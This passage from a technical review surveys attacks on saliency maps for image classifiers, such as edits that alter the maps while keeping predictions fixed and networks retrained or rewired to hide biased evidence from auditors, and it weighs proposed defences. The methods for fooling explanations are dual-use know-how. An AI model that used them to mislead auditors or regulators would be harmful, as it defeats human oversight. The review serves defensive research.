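where $x'$ is the edited image, $h(x')$ its map, $h^t$ the map the attacker wants, and $g$ the network's whole list of class outputs. The second term is stricter than Ghorbani and colleagues' condition, since it holds every output steady and not only the label.

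The attack was tested on six methods on VGG-16, including LRP with the z-plus rule in every layer but the first. Each method was tested on 100 random images, with the map of a different photograph as the target. For all six methods, the edited image's map closely resembled the target and the edit was hard to see. No classification changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The attack gave comparable results for gradient maps on three other networks. In one example, the map shows a sentence stating that it has been manipulated.

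Neither study includes Grad-CAM. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also observe that earlier work of this kind did not specifically challenge CAM methods.

### Curvature

Both groups trace the effect to the non-linearity of deep networks. A small edit changes the gradient of a logit $S$ by approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear classifier $H$ is zero, so the gradient map is the same for every image and no edit can change it.

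Ghorbani and colleagues also analyse a single neuron with a smooth non-linearity, $S = f(w^T x)$, and show that the relative change in a pixel's score can grow with the number of pixels. But the gradient of this neuron is always a multiple of $w$, so every pixel's score changes by the same factor, and normalising the map cancels the change. The pattern of the map can change only if the network has at least one hidden layer. Hidden layers also make it possible to change the map without changing the prediction. For the single neuron, the same edit most disturbs both the map and the output, whereas in deeper networks the edits that most disturb each can be at right angles.

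Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same thing geometrically. Images that give the winning class the same output form a surface in the space of pixel values, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a hillside. To keep the output constant, an attacker must stay on this surface. The gradient is perpendicular to it, just as the steepest way uphill is perpendicular to the contour. On a flat surface the gradient points the same way everywhere, but where the surface bends sharply, even a short step along it changes the gradient's direction, which changes the gradient map.

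For a network with smooth units, they prove that

$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $p$ and $p_0$ are two images on the surface, $d(p,p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby. For example, a circle's curvature is one divided by its radius, so a step of 0.1 turns the perpendicular by 0.01 radians (about half a degree) on a circle of radius 10, but by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) on a circle of radius 0.1.

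The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights. The number $\beta$ comes from softplus, a smooth substitute for the ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

At zero, softplus gives 0.69 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.007 for $\beta = 100$, compared with 0 for the ReLU. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and the bound rises without limit. The surface of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite.

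For an ordinary ReLU network, the upper bound allows a large change in the map but doesn't predict how much the map will change. Two images can also be much farther apart along the surface than in a straight line, so images that look the same may have very different maps. The proof covers gradient maps but not LRP, though Dombrowski and colleagues expect something similar to hold for LRP because their attack worked equally well on it.

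### A shift that the first layer cancels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, constructed a case in which the network's computation stays exactly the same. They add a constant vector $m$ to every image and correct the biases of the first layer to match:

$$x' = x + m, \qquad b' = b - w^T m$$

If the input changes from $x$ to $x'$ and the first-layer biases change from $b$ to $b'$ to compensate, each neuron in that layer still computes $w^T x' + b' = w^T x + b$. All later activations, the output and the gradient therefore stay the same. Because the biases change along with the image, this is more like storing the same pictures in a different number format than attacking the image alone.

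In one experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, subtracting 1 from every pixel moved the values from the range 0 to 1 into the range −1 to 0. A fully connected network was 98.3% accurate in both formats. Plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps stayed identical, but the maps changed for gradient times input, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and LRP.

A neuron with two inputs shows why. Suppose its weights are 2 and 1, its bias is 0, and its input pixels are 1 (pen stroke) and 0 (background). The output is 2, and multiplying each weight by its pixel assigns all of it to the stroke. After the shift, the pixels are 0 and −1 and the bias is 3. The output is still 2, but the products are now 0 for the stroke and −1 for the background.

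When Kindermans and colleagues replaced the uniform shift with a patterned one, a drawing of checkered boxes appeared in the maps. LRP's map changes because zero means something different after the shift. A zero pixel is background in the original format and pen stroke in the new one, so the map compares the digit with a different reference image. This doesn't excuse the change, because a user is unlikely to know that the storage format determines the comparison. Grad-CAM would pass this test, since it uses only late activations and their gradients.

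### Altered networks

An attacker who controls the network can mislead users about every image at once. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) gives the example of a developer whose income classifier relies on race and sex. The developer keeps the bias but retrains the network so that an LRP map no longer shows it. A regulator who checks accuracy and the map then finds nothing wrong.

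They continued the training of three pretrained ImageNet networks with an added penalty on the maps:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{map}}$$

Passive fooling makes the maps uninformative by drawing them all towards the frame of the image, lowering the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, or moving the map's centre. Active fooling makes the maps false, as when Heo and colleagues built composite pictures of an elephant and a fire engine and trained the network so that the map for each class highlighted the other object.

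The table shows how often the manipulation succeeded on 10,000 validation images, or on 200 composite images for the swap. Each row gives the result for the method the network was trained to mislead. For the LRP maps, relevance is propagated back only to a late layer.

| Manipulation | Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
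| Highlight the frame | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Hide the top pixels | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Hide the top pixels | LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Move the centre | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Move the centre | LRP | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Swap (map for "elephant") | Grad-CAM | 1.0% | 76.0% | 4.0% |
| Swap (map for "elephant") | LRP | 94.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% |

Heo and colleagues set their own thresholds for success. For example, an attack meant to move the map's centre succeeded if the centre shifted by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal. The attacks reduced accuracy slightly, in most cases by one to three percentage points. The largest drop was on ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 73.0%.

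Swapping was much harder than passive fooling and failed on DenseNet-121. Where it worked, it showed a weakness in the usual test of class-discriminativeness. The manipulated VGG-19 still gives different maps for "elephant" and "fire engine", so it would pass a test that checks only whether the maps differ.

Training against LRP often changed the Grad-CAM maps too. On VGG-19, it swapped Grad-CAM's "elephant" map in 96.5% of pictures, while training against Grad-CAM itself did so in 1.0%. Networks trained against Grad-CAM mostly kept their LRP maps.

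*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why such retraining is possible. Natural images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values, and the paper uses a theorem that a function with fixed values on such a sheet can have any slope in directions leading off it. Suppose the second pixel is zero in every real image. The functions $x_1$ and $x_1 + 100x_2$ then agree on every real image, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 100). Replacing 100 with any other number would change the gradient but not the accuracy on real images.

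In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) altered VGG-16 without retraining it. They added one feature map to the last convolutional layer, gave it very large values in a pattern of their choice, and connected it to the next layer with large weights. They then lowered that layer's biases by exactly the amount the new feature map contributed, which kept the output the same. Grad-CAM does not account for biases, so the added feature map dominated its weighted sum of feature maps. Every image got a map of a smiley face, and accuracy stayed at 71.59%.

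A subtler version adds a branch that contributes at most 0.01 to the logits but has a slope of 100. Grad-CAM weights feature maps by slope, so it gives this tiny contribution the largest weight. Viering and colleagues made the branch respond to a smiley sticker. The maps matched the original network's when no sticker was present and highlighted the stickers when they were, although the stickers had no special role in the classification. The hidden patches were the reverse case, since they caused the prediction but received little heat.

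The branch adds the same amount to every logit, so it can't change the predicted class, and it would cancel out in a map of the difference between two logits.

Piland and colleagues turned passive fooling into a benchmark, Salience-Hoax Activation Maps. They argue that earlier manipulated maps were arbitrary and therefore unrealistic. Their target map also lights up the edge of the image, but it covers 28 of the 49 cells in DenseNet's grid, so it is about as spread out as the maps of networks trained with human annotations. Networks trained on the hoax maps scored 0.977 at telling live irises from fakes such as printouts and contact lenses, and networks trained on human annotations scored 0.972.

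They also retrained four ImageNet networks for one epoch and measured the mean squared difference between the old and new maps on 5,000 images. For Grad-CAM, the difference ranged from 0.10 on DenseNet-121 to 0.25 on Inception-v3. Grad-CAM++ maps changed less on three networks but more on ConvNeXt-Tiny (0.15 compared with Grad-CAM's 0.11). The comparison lacks a network given an extra epoch of ordinary training, so some of the difference may come from the extra training rather than the hoax. Small gaps between methods probably mean little, since Grad-CAM and HiResCAM scored 0.23 and 0.22 on ResNet-50, even though their maps from its final layer should in theory be identical.

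### Vision-language models and medical images

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP with X-Shift. The paper's maps show how closely each patch of the image matches a caption. The prediction comes from a separate summary of the whole image, so an attacker can try to change the patch representations without changing the summary. In one example, the prediction remained "bench" while the map shifted towards "ground".

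The tests covered three sizes of CLIP. The highest-scoring patches before and after the attack had an intersection over union of 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on the photograph collection MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on another collection, Flickr30k. The Flickr30k maps therefore mostly stayed in place. No class probability changed by more than 0.004.

Babadi and Karimipour's controls weaken the claim that X-Shift redirects maps in a way that ordinary attacks do not. When they removed the terms meant to steer the map, the overlap was 0.72, lower than the 0.79 under the full attack, so the map moved more without the steering. They describe this result the other way round in their text. Ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks also moved the maps further than X-Shift did, although they used 32 times the perturbation and changed the prediction. The study shows that CLIP's patch maps can change while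 its prediction stays the same, but it gives much weaker evidence that an attacker can choose where the maps move.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues compared ten methods on skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each method, they attacked 100 images with a top-k attack that had to preserve the prediction and could change no pixel by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

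The table gives SSIM and an agreement score, both with a maximum of 1. The agreement score measures how much the two maps overlap when they are slightly blurred and treated as probability distributions. The values are for skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays, in that order.

| Method | Network | SSIM | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ResNet-50 | 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.62, 0.76 |
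| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.53, 0.53, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.55, 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | ResNet-50 | 0.62, 0.77, 0.64 | 0.78, 0.74, 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | ViT | 0.95, 1.00, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.96, 0.90 |

Whether Grad-CAM or the plain gradient is more robust depends on the measure. Repetto and colleagues place Grad-CAM among the weaker methods and the plain gradient among the stronger ones, but by SSIM, Grad-CAM is more robust than the plain gradient on all three datasets.

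Grad-CAM did much better under ordinary image damage. Lower contrast barely affected ResNet-50's accuracy on skin lesions, and the Grad-CAM maps kept an SSIM of 0.92. JPEG compression reduced accuracy from 91% to 77% and SSIM to 0.71. Repetto and colleagues count the lower similarity as instability, but the predicted class changed for some of those images, and a good map might well have changed with it.

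The maps from AttnLRP, the version of LRP for transformers, changed the least under attack. This may be partly because the attack had only 100 steps to find an edit. Zheng and colleagues' dual attack, A-SAGE, changed AttnLRP maps almost completely.

### Whether a changed map is wrong

These studies mostly assume that if the answer stays the same, the map should too. Subramanya and colleagues object to this assumption in Ghorbani's work because the network may reach the same answer for an edited image from different evidence, and a faithful map should then change. Suppose a network can recognise a dog by its head or by its coat. An edit that weakens the response to the head and strengthens the response to the coat could leave the logit for "dog" unchanged, and a map that moved from the head to the coat would be correct.

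Ghorbani and colleagues write that a gradient map "correctly" captures the network's sensitivity both before and after the edit. In their view, the network is fragile, not the method. Dombrowski and colleagues held all the outputs constant, but that doesn't settle whether the method is at fault, because the layers below can still compute those outputs differently.

I find the objection only partly convincing for the truck and the cloud. The gradient may be steeper in the cloud after the edit, but that doesn't mean the network now recognises the truck by the cloud. Covering each in turn in the edited image and comparing how far the score falls would help to decide this. The objection is less plausible when the new map copies the outline of a cat from another photograph, because the edited image contains no cat that could be evidence for "dog".

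The objection does not apply to Kindermans and colleagues' test, because every activation above the input is the same before and after the shift. Heo and colleagues tested it directly on retrained networks by disturbing the pixels of 10,000 images, first in the order given by the old map and then in the order given by the new one. Following the old Grad-CAM map reduced the manipulated DenseNet-121's performance about as much as the original network's. Following the new map reduced it less than disturbing pixels at random did. The manipulated network was therefore still using the old evidence, and the new map was wrong.

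### Too sensitive and not sensitive enough

Maps from LRP with the z-plus rule barely depend on the class being explained, yet Dombrowski and colleagues could edit an image so that its map matched that of an unrelated photograph while the output stayed constant. Both results can hold because editing the image changes the activations, whereas choosing another class to explain does not.

A single stability score can't detect this combination. If the score measures how similar maps are before and after a harmless edit, a method that never changes its map scores highest, and Viering and colleagues' smiley face would get a perfect score. If the score instead rises as maps change more, a method that outputs random numbers would score well. To judge a method, researchers need to measure how similar its maps stay under edits that leave both the prediction and its evidence alone, and separately how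 the maps respond to edits that change the prediction through a known part of the image. Repetto and colleagues measured only similarity, so a doctor can't tell from AttnLRP's lead in their test whether its map would change if the diagnosis did.

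## Proposed remedies and the evidence for them

Researchers have tried to make maps more informative by comparing one class with another, changing how networks or explanation methods learn, and using several explanation methods at once. A remedy for insensitive maps should work on edits that change the prediction, and it should keep working when an attacker knows about it. Few of the papers proposing remedies test either requirement.

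### Subtracting the opposite class from an LRP map

After finding that LRP maps barely differ between classes, Gu and colleagues proposed subtracting what the maps have in common. They observed that pixels along strong edges receive high relevance whatever the class, while the pixels that set a class apart receive somewhat more relevance in that class's map than in others. Their method, contrastive LRP, draws one LRP map for the explained class and another for an artificial opposite, such as "not a zebra", and keeps only the positive differences:

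$$R^{\text{contrast}} = \max(0,\; R - R^{\text{opposite}})$$

The method has two variants, which build the opposite of the explained class differently. One spreads the explained class's logit evenly over all the other output neurons and propagates it down. The other starts from the explained class's neuron but reverses the sign of its weights in the last layer, so that relevance flows to the evidence against the class. In both variants the two maps start with the same total relevance, which LRP conserves, so the method can subtract the maps without normalising them.

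On VGG-16, both variants separated zebras from elephants, even in pictures with a herd of each. Gu and colleagues also ran the pointing game on 50,000 ImageNet images. The usual version checks whether the brightest pixel lies inside a box around the object, but always pointing at the centre of the picture does surprisingly well. They therefore kept enough bright pixels to make up a set share of the map's total value, and counted a hit only if all of these pixels lay inside the box. Contrastive LRP consistently beat LRP on AlexNet and VGG-16.

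The table gives the full results of their patch test, which covers the brightest point of the map and measures how far the correct class's score falls.

| Map | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.0766 | 0.0809 |
| Plain gradient | 0.1716 | 0.3760 |
| LRP | 0.1624 | 0.3713 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.2093 | 0.3844 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.2030 | 0.3913 |
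| Guided Backpropagation | 0.1843 | 0.4480 |

In the patch test, contrastive LRP beat LRP by at least 25% on AlexNet but by only 4% to 5% on VGG-16. Guided Backpropagation scored best on VGG-16, although its maps hardly depend on the class. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether subtraction makes a map class-discriminative.

A smaller experiment addresses that question better. For the "toyshop" image, plain LRP had produced nearly the same map for eight neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. The variant with reversed weights produced different maps, highlighting a lion for one neuron, a gorilla for another and a panda for a third. Gu and colleagues then covered the patch that each map marked as most important and recorded the activations of all eight neurons. The largest drop was often in the neuron whose map was used to choose the patch. This shows that the maps contained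 information specific to each neuron, at least for this one image.

Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not fix the underlying problem, which is that z-plus maps converge to a single pattern. In the earlier two-neuron example, the relevance after three layers was (0.504, 0.496) for class A and (0.496, 0.504) for class B. Contrastive LRP would return (0.008, 0) for class A, which becomes (1, 0) when normalised for display. The normalised result looks decisive, but it comes from a difference of less than 1% of the relevance. After ten such layers, the difference would be about 0.0000001, close to the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use.

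Contrastive maps can still be informative despite this objection. Relevance from different parts of an image converges more slowly than relevance at one location, which probably explains why the method could separate a zebra from an elephant beside it. It should have more trouble with two classes whose evidence lies on the same animal. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes remain similar, and an untargeted attack often changes the prediction to a similar class.

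Sixt and colleagues reach the same conclusion about contrastive Excitation Backpropagation, a related method that introduces negative values only at the last fully connected layer. They expect its maps to become insensitive to the class again in a network with more fully connected layers. They suggest propagating negative relevance through the whole network, as DeepLIFT does.

Gu and colleagues tested contrastive LRP on ordinary photographs, without adversarial attacks. Their results therefore don't show whether its maps change when an attack changes the prediction, or whether an attacker who knew about the subtraction could defeat the method.

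### Enhanced Guided Backpropagation

Gu and Tresp applied the same idea to Guided Backpropagation a year later, and did test it on attacked images. They had found that its maps for two classes share almost the same non-zero pixels but differ in strength. They reasoned that pixels with relatively higher values in one map must support that map's class. Their enhanced version normalises both maps and subtracts one from the other. For the red channel, the map that explains class $k$ against class $m$ is

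$$\hat{s}_r^k = \frac{s_r^k}{|s_r^k|}, \qquad D_r^k = \max\big(0,\; \hat{s}_r^k - \hat{s}_r^m\big)$$

where $s_r^k$ is the red channel of the map for class $k$, $|s_r^k|$ is the sum of its values, and $\hat{s}_r^m$ is the red channel of the map for class $m$ after the same normalisation. The method treats green and blue in the same way.

Normalising each channel separately matters because a network may use colours differently for different classes. Suppose the red channel has two pixels, which hold 0.06 and 0.04 of the map's total value for class $k$, and 0.20 and 0.30 for class $m$. If the method divided each map by its overall total, both red differences would be negative and the red channel would be blank. Dividing by the red totals instead gives (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), so the first pixel keeps a difference of 0.2.

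Gu and Tresp measured differences in the maps' average values, which the method's normalisation removes, so the measurement that motivated the method supports it less than it first appears. If one map were a copy of the other at a fifth of the strength, the averages would differ by 80%, but the subtraction would return nothing. The method works only if the two maps have different patterns within their shared pixels, which neither of the paper's two measurements shows directly.

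The better evidence comes from attacked images. In the vulture example, the enhanced map stayed on the head when the attack failed and moved to the wings when it succeeded. Failed attacks are a useful control because they add noise without changing the prediction, so the shift isn't just a response to noise. These are individual examples, however.

Gu and Tresp also disturbed the pixels that the maps highlighted in images altered by a Carlini-Wagner attack. If a map marks the pixels responsible for the wrong answer, disturbing them should weaken the attack. Accuracy partly recovered, and more so with the enhanced maps than with those from the other methods. Disturbing too many pixels lowered accuracy again by destroying the features of the real object.

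Some recovery is expected wherever the pixels are, because a Carlini-Wagner perturbation is only as large as it needs to be to change the prediction, and a little damage may undo it. The advantage over the other methods is therefore more informative than the recovery itself. Gu and Tresp present the test as evidence about the maps and don't claim it is an effective defence.

They also say they assume the attacker doesn't know about their method. An attacker who did know could use the enhanced map in the second term of a dual attack's loss, as ADV² does with other maps. They add that the method may not work with other saliency methods, because it depends on the two maps having zeros in nearly the same places.

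### DiffGradCAM

In Grad-CAM, the equivalent step is to take the gradient of a difference between logits. Piland and colleagues do this in DiffGradCAM by replacing the logit $y^c$ in the formula for Grad-CAM's weights with

$$\Delta^c = y^c - \beta(\text{all other logits})$$

The rest of the method is the same as Grad-CAM. They tried three versions of $\beta$: the mean of the other logits, the largest of them, and a smooth compromise called log-sum-exp:

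$$\beta_{\text{LSE}} = \ln\Big(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{m \neq c} e^{y^m}\Big)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes. In this last version, $\Delta^c$ equals the log-odds of the explained class, $\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, plus a constant that doesn't affect the gradient. Explaining $\Delta^c$ therefore explains the probability that a user sees.

The versions differ greatly in how much weight they give the runner-up class. Suppose "dog" has a logit of 11, "cat" has 10 and the other 998 classes have 0. When explaining "dog", the mean version gives the gradient of the "cat" logit a weight of 0.1%, the log-sum-exp version about 96%, and the largest-logit version 100%.

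Piland and colleagues tested DiffGradCAM on networks they had retrained to produce hoax maps. The table shows the mean squared difference between each method's maps before and after retraining, so lower values mean more resistance. The last column shows how much each method's maps differ from Grad-CAM's on the original networks.

| Subtracted from the logit | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Difference from Grad-CAM |
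|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Grad-CAM) | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 | Below 0.001 |
| Largest | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 | 0.031 to 0.094 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.006 to 0.085 |

Subtracting the mean reduced the change by 55% to 84% on three networks but didn't help on ConvNeXt-Tiny. It probably helped where it did because the retraining works partly by adding something that affects all logits alike, which the subtraction removes. In the seven-class iris task, all three versions kept highlighting relevant features after Grad-CAM had switched to the hoax.

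Piland and colleagues recommend the mean version, partly because its maps match Grad-CAM's on normal networks, but this also means it will probably miss the same changes in prediction that Grad-CAM misses. The other two versions are more promising because they compare the class with its closest competing classes, as the difference map did in the four-cell example.

The theoretical argument for subtracting the mean logit is that subtracting the largest one makes $\Delta^c$ vary more when there are many classes. This argument relies on the other logits being independent draws from one distribution, but the logits of similar classes tend to rise together because those classes share evidence. If two logits have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a variance of only $0.2\sigma^2$, whereas subtracting the mean of many unrelated logits leaves a variance of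 about $\sigma^2$. Subtracting the main rival's logit could therefore be more stable when that rival is a similar class.

The experiments used altered networks and clean images. They didn't include an edit that changes the prediction, or a network retrained to fool DiffGradCAM itself. Piland and colleagues also left out the common test that removes or restores highlighted pixels and records the effect on the network's confidence. They considered it unsuitable for networks with manipulated gradients. Their results therefore show that the maps are harder to alter, but not that the maps are faithful.

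### Training an explainer to react

Zhang and colleagues tried to teach an explanation method to respond to ADV², their dual attack. They worked with RTS, which uses a second network to draw the maps. Grad-CAM and LRP have no trainable parts of their own, so this approach can't be applied to them directly. During training, they attacked each image $x$ with ADV² to produce $x'$ and added a term to the usual loss:

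$$\ell_{\text{aid}} = -\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert_1$$

Here $g$ is the network that generates the maps. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the two maps become more different, so the network learns to produce a different map for the attacked image. Zhang and colleagues call this adversarial interpretation distillation.

One test of the retrained network used random noise at two strengths, which caused the classifier to get 3% and 30% of the test images wrong. On misclassified images, the retrained network's maps differed from the clean maps much more than ordinary RTS's maps did. ADV² had produced maps like the clean ones against ordinary RTS, but it failed to do so against the retrained network. The two versions of RTS produced almost the same maps on clean images, so the extra training did little harm to those maps.

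This is the only remedy here that its developers tested on attacks designed to change the prediction while preserving the map. They also assumed that the attacker has full access to the explainer. However, they tested the remedy on the same kind of attack they used in training. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that stronger or specially adapted attacks often get around defences of this sort.

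The new loss also rewards a different map without specifying where the heat should go. The network could therefore reduce the loss by recognising traces of an attack and drawing anything unusual, which would signal the attack without explaining the new prediction. The loss also doesn't discourage the map from changing when noise leaves the prediction unchanged, as the weaker noise did for most images, so a reactive explainer could replace insensitive maps with fragile ones.

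### Training a classifier for stable maps

Most work on training instead aims to make networks resist attacks, which reduces the need for maps that reveal wrong answers. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, add Grad-CAM maps to this procedure. Part of their loss is

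$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x') \rVert_2$$

The first term measures how much the class probabilities $f$ change between the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$. The second penalises any change in the Grad-CAM map $\Phi$. The reasoning is that if a small edit barely alters the map, the prediction should stay the same. ADV² is a counterexample because it changes the prediction while preserving the map.

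The training made ResNet-50 much more resistant to attack. On SUN09, one of eight test sets of photographs, accuracy under PGD rose from 7.0% with ordinary training to 52.2%. Clean accuracy was 83.6%, so the attack still turned a correct answer into a wrong one on at least 31% of the images. The penalty on map changes applies to those images too. In their visual examples, Chen and colleagues count a heatmap that stays on the dog under attack as a success, without separating cases where the network still recognises the dog from cases where it doesn't.

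Another term in their loss pulls each Grad-CAM map towards a greyscale copy of the photograph. This term needs no human annotation, but it rewards high values on bright pixels, so for a black dog in snow it would favour the snow. It also encourages the map to resemble the image regardless of what the network predicts.

Two tests of faithfulness gave conflicting results. Chen and colleagues found that removing the highlighted region lowered the score more than it did for the ordinary network on seven of the eight collections, which suggests that the maps highlighted pixels that mattered more to the prediction. But keeping only the highlighted region also lowered the score more than it did for the ordinary network on seven of the eight, so the region usually left out more of what the network needed.

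Chen and colleagues tried four kinds of attack on the predictions, including a PGD attack with full access to the network. They did not report a dual attack. Their guarantees are also hard to apply to these maps, because the proof assumes that the explanation is the gradient with respect to the input, and Grad-CAM is not that gradient.

### Robust training with smoother features

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) found that adversarial training, without including the maps in the loss, concentrates plain gradient maps and integrated gradients on fewer pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for networks with one hidden layer in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. Under a closely related training objective, making the network resist a small change to every pixel amounts to penalising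 the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which tends to push many of them towards zero.

A sparse map can still be unstable. Bhusal and colleagues measured how much the maps changed relative to the change in the logits, so a higher score means less stability. For gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, adversarial training raised the score from 11.03 to 13.12. Adding a block near the start of the network that slightly blurs its feature maps, mixes the channels and adds the result to the original features lowered the score to 11.77.

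On CIFAR-10, the blurring made almost no difference to the score, which was 2.33 with ordinary training, 2.55 with adversarial training and 2.54 with the added block. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% and raised accuracy under attack from 4.8% to 54.3%. The blurring barely affected either accuracy.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps from the three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 and later chose the most comprehensible of the three maps for an image.

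| Training | Enough information to understand the decision | Trust in the classification | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

These ratings show which maps people find clear and convincing. The students didn't have to distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, so the study can't show whether clearer maps help people notice errors. A map that neatly outlines the object could also score well for trust, even if it barely changes when an attack changes the prediction.

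The study measured the maps' stability only under noise that left the prediction unchanged, which avoids counting a justified change in the map as a fault. But it didn't test whether the maps change when the prediction does, and it didn't cover Grad-CAM, LRP or attacks on the maps.

### Opposite goals in training

Of the two losses that include maps, the one from Zhang and colleagues rewards a difference between the clean and attacked maps, while the one from Chen and colleagues penalises it. Neither accounts for whether the attack worked. Training with the first may make a network fragile, and training with the second may make it insensitive.

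The conflict largely disappears if the loss depends on the prediction. A developer could penalise changes in the map only when the predicted class stays the same, and reward them when it changes:

$$\ell_{\text{map}} = \begin{cases} d & \text{if the prediction is unchanged} \\ \max(0,\; \mu - d) & \text{if the prediction has changed} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the maps before and after the edit, and $\mu$ is the distance beyond which the reward stops increasing. Bhusal and colleagues apply the first condition when they measure stability, but none of these papers trains a network with both conditions.

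Even this loss would sometimes reward the wrong map, because the second condition would move the map even when the evidence for the old and new classes lies in the same place. Edits with a known location would give a better training signal. A developer could paste in a patch that forces a new class and reward heat on the patch, rather than any change in the map. An attacker could still optimise against the result, so it would need testing with new dual attacks.

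### Using several explanation methods

Zhang and colleagues also suggest showing users maps from several different methods. An edit that preserves one method's map usually changes another's, so a user who compares them might notice that something is wrong. In the patch experiments by Subramanya and colleagues, for example, occlusion maps often highlighted patches that Grad-CAM missed.

One difficulty is deciding when a disagreement matters, because different methods produce different maps even for clean images. If each of four methods wrongly flags 5% of clean images and their errors are independent, a system that raises an alarm whenever any method flags an image will wrongly flag about 19% of clean images. Requiring all four to agree would cause fewer false alarms but let an attacker avoid detection by deceiving a single method.

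Zhang and colleagues raise the more serious objection that an attacker can target all the methods at once, just by adding a term for each map to the ADV² loss. Each extra map restricts the attacker further, but an image has so many adjustable pixels that several maps may not be restrictive enough. Zhang and colleagues left both the combined defence and the attack on it to later work, so the only evidence for the defence is the low transfer between methods.

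For mistakes made without an attacker, the value of combining methods depends on whether they have different weaknesses. If Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and z-plus LRP all highlight the same animal before and after the prediction changes, their agreement may reflect a shared weakness. A contrastive map would be a more useful addition because it shows which parts of the image favor the new class over the old one, which the other three don't show.
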